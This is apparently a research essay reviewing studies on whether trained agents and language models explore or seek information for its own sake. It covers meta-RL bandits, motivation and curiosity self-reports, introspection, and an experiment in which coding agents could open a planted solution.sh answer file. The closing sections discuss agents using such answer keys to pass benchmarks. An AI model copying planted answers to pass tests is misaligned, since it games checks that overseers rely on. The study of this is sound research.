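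If training had included many such short games, the checking habit would have lowered the reward, and the algorithm would have tended to weaken it. A habit can therefore become something like a value only where training rarely penalises it. Curiosity is a plausible candidate when looking takes little effort and has some chance of helping. For example, a coding agent can open legacy_7.dat in one step, and a file like that will occasionally contain the bug. If its training penalises a wasted step little or not at all, checking too much barely lowers the reward.

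Evolution is the standard example of a gap between what a process selects for and what its products care about. A third commenter on Soares's page observes that evolution favoured a fear of death because the dead leave no further descendants, but that having a million offspring wouldn't make the commenter content to die. The example shows that such a gap is possible, but it is little evidence of how often reinforcement learning produces one or whether curiosity would result. A trained model might instead pursue the reward itself, or something else that accompanied it in training.

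### Agents that learned to experiment

Meta-reinforcement learning is the method for studying exploration as a means to an end. Trainers give an agent many related tasks, and within each task it can use what happened earlier to do better later. Because the details change from task to task, a memorised solution doesn't work. The agent does best by learning how to find out what the current task requires.

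*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a clear case, in which an agent chose among eleven arms. One of the first ten, picked at random each game, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave a small reward whose size identified the best arm, so 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. On the first pull, this informative arm gave 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gave 1.4. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the best arm. Even in a game of two pulls, that strategy would earn 5.55 on average, compared with 3.2 for searching through the other arms.

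The agent gave up 0.85 for a piece of information, which looks like curiosity, but it stopped after one pull. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at what such agents learn. They trained small networks with memory on 20-step, two-armed problems and compared them with the best possible strategy, which is known for these problems. The networks earned almost exactly as much as the ideal strategy, and their internal states corresponded closely to the ideal agent's running record of what it had seen.

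An ideal agent of this kind values information only for the reward it will bring, so the result fits exploration as a means to reward. It rules out a strong preference for useless information, which would have reduced reward. A weak preference could have gone unnoticed, because the comparison in the two-armed problems measured differences in reward. A network that chose the more informative arm whenever both arms were equally good for its total reward would score the same as one that chose at random in those cases.

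Training can make an agent drawn to the unknown or averse to it, but ordinary task reward does neither in an agent that has learned its task perfectly. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that ordinary meta-training produces agents that treat an unfamiliar situation as if they knew its odds. After the researchers changed the training procedure, their agents responded to the lack of knowledge itself.

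### What exploration needs in order to emerge

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, studied when exploration appears without a bonus for it. They proposed three conditions: the environment must stay the same long enough for information to be useful again, the agent must remember what it found, and training must credit early actions for later rewards. A coding agent meets versions of all three within one run, because the code base mostly stays the same, earlier output remains in the model's input, and passing a test at the end rewards the steps that led to it.

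The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action in a game with three arms and in Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into holes. Each game or grid lasted for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a random player's average and 1 is the score of a player who knows everything in advance.

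| Average episodes before a change | Three arms | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Reducing memory had a similar effect. In the three-armed game, the score fell from 0.70 to −0.05 when memory was cut from 1,024 tokens to 32. In Frozen Lake, which takes longer to play, a smaller cut from 1,024 tokens to 256 lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

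Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without repetition or memory. Their results support a weaker claim, because the researchers mostly inferred exploration from reward. When the arms change after every episode, earlier discoveries are useless, so an agent that explored eagerly would score no better than one that didn't. Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by design, also scored about zero in that condition. The experiment therefore shows that exploration stops increasing reward, which is a good reason to expect training not to produce it, but it doesn't show that the agent stopped exploring.

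Rentschler and Roberts trained a version of the agent with no credit for rewards from later episodes, which should have removed its incentive to explore. Unexpectedly, it did about as well as before in the three-armed game. They suspect that the model was doing something like Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a plausible guess about each arm's payoff from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess. Arms it knows little about sometimes get high guesses, so the agent tries them. The model's estimates seemed to vary almost at random with the details of its history, and its choices became steadier as it gathered experience.

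If that explanation is right, the model explored without choosing any action in order to learn from it. By the definitions used here, that is exploration but not curiosity. This exploration was also less effective in Frozen Lake, where an agent needs several deliberate steps to learn anything. The score there was 0.41 without credit for later episodes and 0.67 with it. Some agents never found the goal, and others wasted time walking into walls.

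### When training never discovers that exploring pays

Training may fail to find exploration even where it is the best strategy. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman, 2023) reports that leading meta-reinforcement-learning methods get stuck without exploring when exploring means giving up early reward. This can happen with the two arms because an untrained agent doesn't yet know how to use what it learns from B. If it tries B and then returns to A whatever the result, it earns 0.1 less than if it had stayed with A. The algorithm therefore discourages trying B before the agent has learned to act on the result, which is what would make trying B worthwhile.

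Norman's remedy is to train one policy only to explore and another only to exploit what the first finds. This outperformed the usual methods when exploring meant giving up reward at first, but it abandons the idea that one ordinary reward will produce both behaviors. Rentschler and Roberts avoided the difficulty by training only on data from random actions, so the agent saw the results of trying every arm without having to take the risk itself.

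### Language models with more than one attempt

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the approach to Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. In their method, LaMer, the model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a note on what went wrong, then tries again with access to its earlier attempts and notes. An early action earns credit for success in later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 if the success comes one attempt later and by 0.36 if it comes two attempts later.

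This factor determines whether exploring is worthwhile. With three pulls of the slot machines, trying B first is worthwhile only if the factor is above about 0.37, because below that the future counts for too little. In the experiments, 0.6 worked best for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and for WebShop, a simulated online store. A factor of 0.9 worked better for Minesweeper, where the player has to deduce the position of hidden mines.

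Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same number of training attempts but treated each one as a separate game. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the strongest of four ordinary methods.

| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
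| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better within three attempts, as one would expect from a model that spends part of its first attempt finding things out. The improvement in Sokoban must come from correcting bad plans instead, because the whole board is visible. The notes seem to matter a great deal. When the model saw its past moves but not the notes, it solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles, fewer than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

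The researchers also measured how much the model's sequences of moves varied when it played the same game repeatedly. The original model, without further training, varied most. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its play much more uniform, and LaMer fell in between. By this measure, LaMer preserved existing variety more than it created any. The original model's variety was of little use, since it solved only 8.6% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts.

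The size of LaMer's advantage is uncertain. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained LaMer in *MAGE* as a comparison for their own method and found it behind the best ordinary method in Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%). It was slightly ahead on simulated household tasks and well ahead at noughts and crosses. They used the same base model but let it reason at length before acting, which may explain part of the difference. Their own method solved every WebShop task by the fifth attempt. It rewards improvement from one attempt to the next, so an early failure barely lowers the reward if a success follows. This reward still depends only on task scores, but it encourages exploration more than ordinary task reward does, so the result is weaker evidence that exploration arises unprompted.

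Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of the idea in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle, Hangman and blackjack, with three episodes of each, and rewarded only success. They switched off the term that some algorithms add to keep a model's choices varied, and did not tell the model to reflect on its failures. Then they tested it on two games it had never trained on: a maze in which it could see only the squares around it, and Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess.

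In the third episode, the trained model solved 55% of the mazes, compared with 45% for a model trained on single episodes of the same games and 22% for the original model. In Mastermind, the trained model succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for the original model and only 21% for the single-episode model. A strategy specific to Wordle wouldn't help in a maze, so the model seems to have learned something general about using early attempts to inform later ones.

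Lin and colleagues also counted how many new squares of the maze each model visited in its second episode after failing the first. The original model averaged 1.64, the single-episode model 4.11 and the model with cross-episode training 4.69. Most of the increase came with ordinary single-episode reinforcement learning, which can also encourage exploration because a player who sees only nearby squares has to search for the exit within one episode. Cross-episode training mainly added the ability to use what earlier attempts had revealed.

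None of these experiments tests whether a language model has come to value information for its own sake. In LaMer, the attempts end as soon as one succeeds, so the model never gets to explore when it has no more reward to gain. The maze comes closer, since the model plays again after a success and any route that reaches the exit within nine moves earns the full reward. A model that explores only to earn reward has no reason to leave a route that works. If a model detoured into unseen corridors after a success more often than random changes of route would explain, that would be a sign that it was exploring for more than the reward. Lin and colleagues reported visits to new squares only for attempts that followed a failure.

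## What do language models say about their own motivation and curiosity?

Two studies from 2026 looked for drives in language models in the most direct way, by asking the models, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Motivation in Large Language Models* concludes that models behave as if they have motivation. *Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models can act in ways that look curious but have no intrinsic trait of curiosity. Self-descriptions prove little on their own, so both teams also checked whether the models' answers matched their behavior.

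### Rating 1,305 tasks

The motivation study used five models released in 2024, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers showed each model 1,305 tasks, one at a time, and asked it to rate its motivation to do each one from 1 to 100. The ratings covered the whole scale, though a helpful assistant might be expected to give a high number every time.

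The ratings were also repeatable. Each model rated every task twice, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. The two ratings of the same task differed by an average of 16 points for Llama and about 5 for the other models. Task category accounted for 68% of the variance in the ratings, and coding tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive ones low ratings. One model said it had little motivation to count to a billion because the task was repetitive and would take a long time.

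The researchers also asked for separate ratings of interest, challenge, value, confidence and fear. Interest correlated with overall motivation at 0.93, and confidence at 0.78. However, the model gave all the ratings in a single reply, with overall motivation last, so it could have based that rating on the others. The high correlations may show only that models write consistent answers.

In separate sessions, the models carried out the tasks, and GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. Motivation ratings given before the task had a correlation of 0.33 with the average grade, so they account for about 11% of the variance in the grades. For ratings given after the task, the correlation was 0.41. This higher figure is harder to interpret, because the model's answer is already in its context when it rates its motivation, and it may lower the rating if the answer is poor.

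The researchers also gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it, but stopped the output once the model had chosen. When a model chose the same task on both of two tries, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. The chosen task had the higher rating in 57.6% of pairs, ranging from 49% for GPT-4o mini to 66% for GPT-4o. Ties may explain some of the low figures, since neither task has the higher rating in a tie. The models rated and chose tasks in separate sessions, so they weren't simply acting on a number they had just written.

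### Promises, threats and discouragement

The researchers then put one of ten short prefixes before each task. Eight were meant to raise motivation, for example by promising $1,000 for completing the task or threatening punishment. The other two were meant to lower it by describing the task as meaningless or too difficult to be worth the effort. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Prefix | Motivation before the task (1–100) | Grade (1–7) | Length of answer (tokens) |
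|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.15 | 412 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.34 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 5.33 | 524 |
| Money | 82.4 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 411 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.00 | 381 |

All eight motivating prefixes raised reported motivation, but none raised the average grade. The grade went up significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of a model and a motivating prefix, Gemini with the competition prefix. The threat of punishment raised reported motivation by 12 points and led to the worst grades. Much of that drop came from Llama, whose average fell from 5.28 to 3.75, but the other four models also did worse.

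The two discouraging prefixes lowered the grades of all five models. They usually lowered reported motivation too, although GPT-4o's rose from 82 to 86 with the prefix describing the task as futile.

The researchers reasonably conclude that motivational framing has a causal effect on behaviour, since they added the same prefixes whatever the task was. But this doesn't show that the framing works by changing a motivation that the model then reports. If it worked that way, a threat that raises reported motivation should not make the answers worse. The effect of discouragement also has a simpler explanation. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so a model may write less when told that there is no point in trying hard. Answers were 14% shorter with the futility prefix and 30% shorter with the meaninglessness prefix.

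Framing had a larger effect on choices. Given two tasks, the models chose one 81% of the time when the researchers added a prefix promising money for it, and 12.5% of the time when the prefix described it as futile. Without a prefix, the figure would be 50%.

### What else a motivation rating could measure

Ability probably explains part of the link between ratings and grades. The task set includes 169 tasks that involve physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse for ethical or legal reasons. It also includes tasks such as counting to a billion, which no model could finish because the researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens. A model that identifies such a task as impossible may give it a low rating, choose the other task when it can, and get a poor grade if it has to try. A model could do all of this without anything like motivation. A fairer test would use only tasks that the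 model does about equally well.

The ratings may also reflect what people enjoy. The researchers asked 162 people about 60 of the tasks. Some estimated how motivated a typical person would be to do each task, and the others did the same for an AI system. The models' ratings correlated with both the estimates for people (0.47) and those for AI systems (0.39), although the two sets of estimates did not correlate significantly with each other. Participants expected people to be highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter and a model to have little motivation, but the models reported high motivation. A model could learn from human writing that people like helping animals, and give this answer without any tendency to seek out such work.

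The judge is another weak point, because GPT-4o was also one of the five models and therefore graded its own answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that, for one trait related to helpfulness, models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with scores from language-model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same answers. This suggests that a self-report and a model's judgment can agree for reasons that human raters don't see. However, that study compared models instead of tasks, so it doesn't show that the grades in the motivation study are wrong.

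### A curiosity questionnaire and three games

Wang and colleagues started from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure curiosity in people. Its 24 statements cover six kinds of curiosity, and respondents rate from 1 to 7 how well each statement describes them. Joyous exploration is enthusiasm for new knowledge and experiences. Deprivation sensitivity is the frustration of leaving a problem unsolved, which resembles Loewenstein's account of curiosity. Stress tolerance is the ability to cope with the anxiety of new situations, and thrill seeking is willingness to take risks for new experiences. Overt social curiosity means actively finding out about other people, and covert social curiosity means being interested in them without approaching them.

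The researchers gave the questionnaire to nine models, 100 times each, and compared the results with published data from people. The table shows the average scores of five of the models.

| | Joyous exploration | Deprivation sensitivity | Stress tolerance | Thrill seeking | Overt social | Covert social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 6.20 | 4.40 | 4.71 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 4.88 | 2.90 |
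| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.92 | 4.38 | 6.01 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.60 | 5.45 | 3.75 | 4.18 | 5.28 | 3.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.25 | 5.60 | 4.18 | 4.40 | 5.50 | 4.15 |
| People | 5.03 | 4.54 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 4.86 | 4.16 |

All nine models scored at least as high as people on joyous exploration and deprivation sensitivity, and lower than people on stress tolerance and thrill seeking. Wang and colleagues attribute the low thrill seeking to safety training. However, they report positive effect sizes for thrill seeking in GPT-4o and DeepSeek, which doesn't match those models' below-human averages.

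The researchers then adapted three games from psychology to see whether the models' choices fit this profile. In the first, a model fills in the missing letters of a nine-letter word to earn a bonus and can then choose to see the correct answer. Wang and colleagues describe looking at the answer as free, but in the prompt they warn the model that it will lose part of its bonus if it looks. If the model treats this loss as real, choosing to look resembles the monkeys' choice to give up juice for information. But the bonus exists only in the prompt, and a model may look simply because it is unsure of its guess and is trying to get the word right.

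In the second game, the model is in a submarine and chooses which of two windows to open. It may know which fish is behind one window, while the other could show any of several fish or something unknown. Wang and colleagues use this game to measure thrill seeking, but psychologists designed it to study scientific curiosity in children. Curiosity seems the better interpretation, because opening a window teaches you nothing if you already know what is behind it. Most models chose uncertainty less often than people did, which is evidence against their being strong information seekers.

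In the third game, the tested model talks for ten rounds with a stranger, played by another language model. The score is the number of personal questions the tested model asks. To exclude irrelevant questions, the researchers counted only conversations in which it correctly guessed the stranger's personality type at the end, but this may also have favoured conversations with more questions.

The models generally scored higher on the word game and the conversation than on the submarine game, which Wang and colleagues take to agree with the questionnaire results. The researchers still deny that the models have a trait of curiosity, based on how stable the answers are and where in the network they form.

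### Do the results rule out a trait?

One of these reasons is that the models answered less consistently than people did. Wang and colleagues measured consistency with McDonald's omega, a coefficient that is high when the answers to related statements rise and fall together. People scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on the six scales, GPT-4o between 0.65 and 0.91, and Gemini between 0.29 and 0.61.

These numbers aren't really comparable. Among people, the coefficient is high if those who agree with one statement about exploring also tend to agree with the others, so it depends on differences between individuals. With 100 runs of a single model, the differences come from the random choice of tokens. A model with a fixed level of curiosity would give the same answers every time. DeepSeek, for example, gave the highest score on joyous exploration in every run. The study lists its omega as 1, but the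 coefficient has no clear meaning when nothing varies.

Wang and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 7B's scores shifted on all six scales when they gave it the persona of a curious student or a human with no emotions. A short instruction can therefore override the self-report, but the model may still have a stable disposition without the instruction, since a curious person could also fill in the form as someone bored.

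The last piece of evidence comes from the layers of Qwen2.5 7B, which process the input in sequence. A technique called the logit lens shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The curiosity score stayed close to zero until the last four layers and then rose sharply. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that curiosity forms late in the computation and doesn't drive the whole of it.

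But the logit lens tracks the model's answer to the questionnaire, and that answer may form late whatever the question is about. The researchers could check this by asking the same model to rate something unrelated to its character, such as the length of a text, on the same scale. If that score also appears only in the last layers, late formation isn't specific to questions about curiosity. Earlier layers might also contain relevant information in a form that the logit lens can't translate into a token. Finding a drive would require the kind of removal test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose.

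The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Wang and colleagues draw. They show that answers to a curiosity questionnaire are easy to change and poor evidence of a trait, but they don't show that the trait is absent.

### Training models to question themselves

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a curious style of reasoning is useful even if the model isn't curious. They told models to ask and answer their own questions, such as "why" and "what if", while working on a problem. On a test that requires finding clues in a long text, GPT-4o mini solved 38.2% of the problems without special instructions, 42.8% when told to think step by step and 45.2% when told to question itself.

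They then trained three smaller models on different kinds of worked examples: plain reasoning, reasoning with second thoughts and corrections, and plain examples that GPT-4o had rewritten to include more self-questioning. After this fine-tuning, the models went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers in the required format. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

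| Model and test | Before training | Plain | Second thoughts | Self-questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, clues | 25.0 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 22.4 | 34.2 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, clues | 48.7 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, maths | 61.8 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, clues | 40.3 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 52.4 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 64.8 |

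Self-questioning did best in every row, but the questions themselves may not be the reason. The models also wrote more after training on self-questioning. On maths problems, Qwen averaged 729 tokens, compared with 576 after training on plain reasoning. GPT-4o may also have improved the examples in other ways when it rewrote them. A better comparison would use examples of equal length from the same author, with and without the questions. Even that would test a way of solving problems that earns reward, which a model could learn without becoming more likely to look for information it doesn't need.

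### Broad traits and specific intentions

Personality studies show more generally that models' self-reports can be only weakly linked to their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and another on self-control. Post-trained models described themselves as more open and less neurotic than base models did, and their answers varied less. Openness is the Big Five trait closest to curiosity, so this finding supports the idea that post-training makes a model describe itself as curious.

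The researchers then compared the self-reports of 12 post-trained models with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. Giving a model an agreeable persona strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little effect on its sycophancy.

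This seems to contradict the motivation study, where self-reports did predict choices. One likely reason is that the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a particular gambling game. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour, but when the questions about intentions and the behavioural test were in the same conversation, stated intentions and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to what psychologists find in people.

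The link often disappeared when the researchers moved the test to a separate conversation. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to about zero. With all the tests combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive link. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that a model tends to adopt an attitude it has just been asked to evaluate. None of their tests measured curiosity, but a model that has just called itself curious might likewise ask more questions for the rest of the conversation.

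This explanation doesn't work for the motivation study, which collected ratings and choices in separate sessions. But both sessions contained the same task description. If language models generally respond favorably to descriptions of coding tasks, a model will rate those tasks highly and choose them often, whether or not the rating describes anything particular to that model.

### Can models report their internal states?

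Researchers can test a model's self-reports by checking whether the model knows something about itself that others don't. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel but other people have to infer from your face or what you tell them. If a model's self-reports depend on privileged access, they should predict its behaviour better than another model's guesses do.

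The evidence is mixed on whether language models can report accurately on themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It made more accurate predictions than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But in another experiment, models' judgments about whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

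*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can report their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick tokens. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, models often reported a high temperature even when it was low. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than another model that saw the same request and sentence. The models seem to have inferred the answer from the text.

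One could apply the same test to motivation by checking whether GPT-4o's ratings predict GPT-4o's choices better than Gemini's ratings do. This would not require a new experiment, because the data from the motivation study are public. If Gemini's ratings predicted those choices just as well, GPT-4o's ratings would mostly reflect how language models in general rate the tasks.

Other researchers have changed a model's internal state and checked whether it could detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they added the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as writing in capital letters, while the model was answering a simple question. When they asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model sometimes named the concept. The paper describes this as a limited form of introspective awareness and warns that the situation is unlike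 anything a model encounters in ordinary use. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an open model with 32 billion parameters could also detect such changes.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical. In tests where a model has to classify its own internal states, the correct answer was often predictable from the input alone. When the researchers removed that clue, accuracy fell almost to chance.

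### Ratings of interest

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) come closest to testing reports of curiosity directly. They studied eight open models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters and built probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To build the interest probe, they told a model to act bored or interested and recorded how its internal activity differed. Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns, and after every reply they asked it to rate each state from 0 to 9. They left these questions out of the rest of the conversation.

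Over the ten turns, the average rating of interest rose while the interest probe's reading fell. For all four states, probe readings taken before the rating question were poor predictors of the ratings. Even where a model showed a clear positive relationship, these earlier readings explained only 2% of the variance in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for readings taken just after the question. The question had changed the internal state, and the ratings matched the state after that change more closely than the state before it. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the readings just as much, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings.

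The ratings depend partly on the internal states. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity towards one end of a probe's scale, the rating changed in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But ratings often matched a different internal state better than the one being rated. In Llama 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe much more closely than the wellbeing probe.

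The probes have limits too, since they may detect how interested a reply sounds instead of a lasting state behind it. Still, a rating that doesn't match even the tone of the previous reply is a poor measure of interest. Among the model sizes Martorell and Bianchi tested, larger models were no better at reporting their state before the question.

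## Do language models look for information nobody asked them to find?

Models' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence of curiosity, so several teams have given models something to find and recorded what the models did. The results vary a lot between models and set-ups. Coding agents often don't open a file that contains the complete answer to their task. In a game that offered no reward for learning, most models learned about one recipe out of six, but one model learned them all.

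### Leaving the answer where the agent will see it

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like the legacy_7.dat example. The researchers took three sets of test tasks for agents and put the full solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it. For Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs such as processing data or configuring a server) and SWE-Bench Verified (real bugs in public code), they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where the agent handles emails, notes and calendars by sending commands to simulated apps, they added a command to the help page, described as returning the complete solution.

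The researchers wanted to measure "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. This is easier to satisfy than stricter definitions of curiosity, because the solution is obviously useful, so even an agent whose only goal is to pass the test has a good reason to open it.

Each agent tried every task ten times. A run counts as a discovery if the solution file or command shows up in the model's input, and as an interaction if the agent then issues a command that refers to it, for instance to read the file. The researchers also calculated how likely at least one interaction is in k attempts:

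interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number that included an interaction, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The metric averages the result over all tasks. If an agent opens the file in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, interaction@1 for that task is 0.3 and interaction@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If c instead counts successful attempts, the same formula gives pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

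The table shows the percentages for single attempts. The last column is the share of runs that used the solution divided by the share that found it.

| Benchmark | Model | Found it | Used it | Used it when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A Reasoning | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
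| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A Reasoning | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AppWorld | Command A Reasoning | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

All three models date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers had fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on tasks similar to those in Terminal-Bench.

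Engländer and colleagues conclude that, even under the best conditions, agents ignore the solution in most runs where they discover one. This is true on AppWorld and SWE-Bench, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used the solution in most of the runs where they found it.

The Terminal-Bench results are also weaker evidence of unprompted curiosity than they seem. The standard prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task, so an agent that opened solution.sh was following instructions. With a plain prompt that didn't mention exploring, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs, which is the better estimate of what it does when nobody asks it to look.

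### What makes agents look more often

When researchers told gpt-oss-120b to explore its environment first, its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 23% to 29%. Adding "Be curious" and advice not to assume that the instructions described the best approach raised the figure only to 30%. The more specific instruction to investigate every file had a much larger effect, bringing it to 37%.

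gpt-oss-120b also used the solution more often on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench when it was set to reason more before acting. On Terminal-Bench, it used the solution in 11% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting, 28% at the medium setting and 37% at the highest. This was partly because it found the file more often, but even among runs where it found the file, the share in which it used the solution rose from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, use rose from under 1% to 17%. In AppWorld, it stayed close to zero at every setting.

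Sampling temperature made almost no difference to how often the agent opened the file on Terminal-Bench, which is evidence that it didn't do so by chance. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so an agent that opened the file only because of an unlikely draw would almost never open it.

On SWE-Bench, giving agents a dedicated file editor in addition to a command line made them look around less. With the editor, gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one program for running the model and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing right away, whereas one without it has to look around first.

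They also report that the conditions that produce the most environmental curiosity produce the best results on the original tasks, which have no planted solutions. This held for the prompts. Telling gpt-oss-120b to investigate every file raised its success on the original Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%. It didn't hold for the editor, which led agents to look around less but solve more tasks. In the second program, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the original SWE-Bench tasks with the editor and only 5.8% without it. An agent may have less need to look around when it knows how to do its job.

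Investigating can even hurt performance. In one variant, the researchers encrypted the solution and left a hint file that explained how to decrypt it. The agent tried to use the hint in about 20% of runs. Its success rate was 37.9%, lower than the 44.5% with no planted solution, perhaps because it spent effort on decryption that it needed for the task.

### Did the models refuse to cheat?

The models may have noticed the solution and left it alone. Developers don't want a coding model to pass tests by copying the answers, and a model trained not to do this might skip a file called solution.sh. It could then look incurious even though it was behaving as its developers intended.

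Engländer and colleagues also checked whether agents ignored the solution because they suspected a trap. They used GLM-4.7 to sort every run that ignored the solution into one of five categories, based on the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each discovery. It found no run in which the agent suspected a trap. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 50% of these runs, and in another 45% it mentioned it but made no plan to look at it. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the runs contained no mention of the solution.

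There was no category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. The closest was a stated preference for solving the task independently, which accounted for 0.2% to 4.9% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Open refusals to cheat were therefore probably rare. But a model can skip a file without writing down why, and training could make it avoid answer keys without reasoning about them.

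The researchers also argue that an agent deliberately avoiding the solution wouldn't use it more when given more time to reason. The SWE-Bench result supports this argument best because the prompt didn't tell the agent to investigate every file. When a prompt does include that instruction, more time to reason might just make the agent follow it more carefully.

Renaming the solution file provides better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of runs when the file was called solution.sh and in 37.5% when it was called README.md. The name README.md doesn't suggest an answer key, so a model that avoided answer keys should have opened that file more often. A refusal to cheat is therefore an unlikely explanation for this model's behavior on this benchmark.

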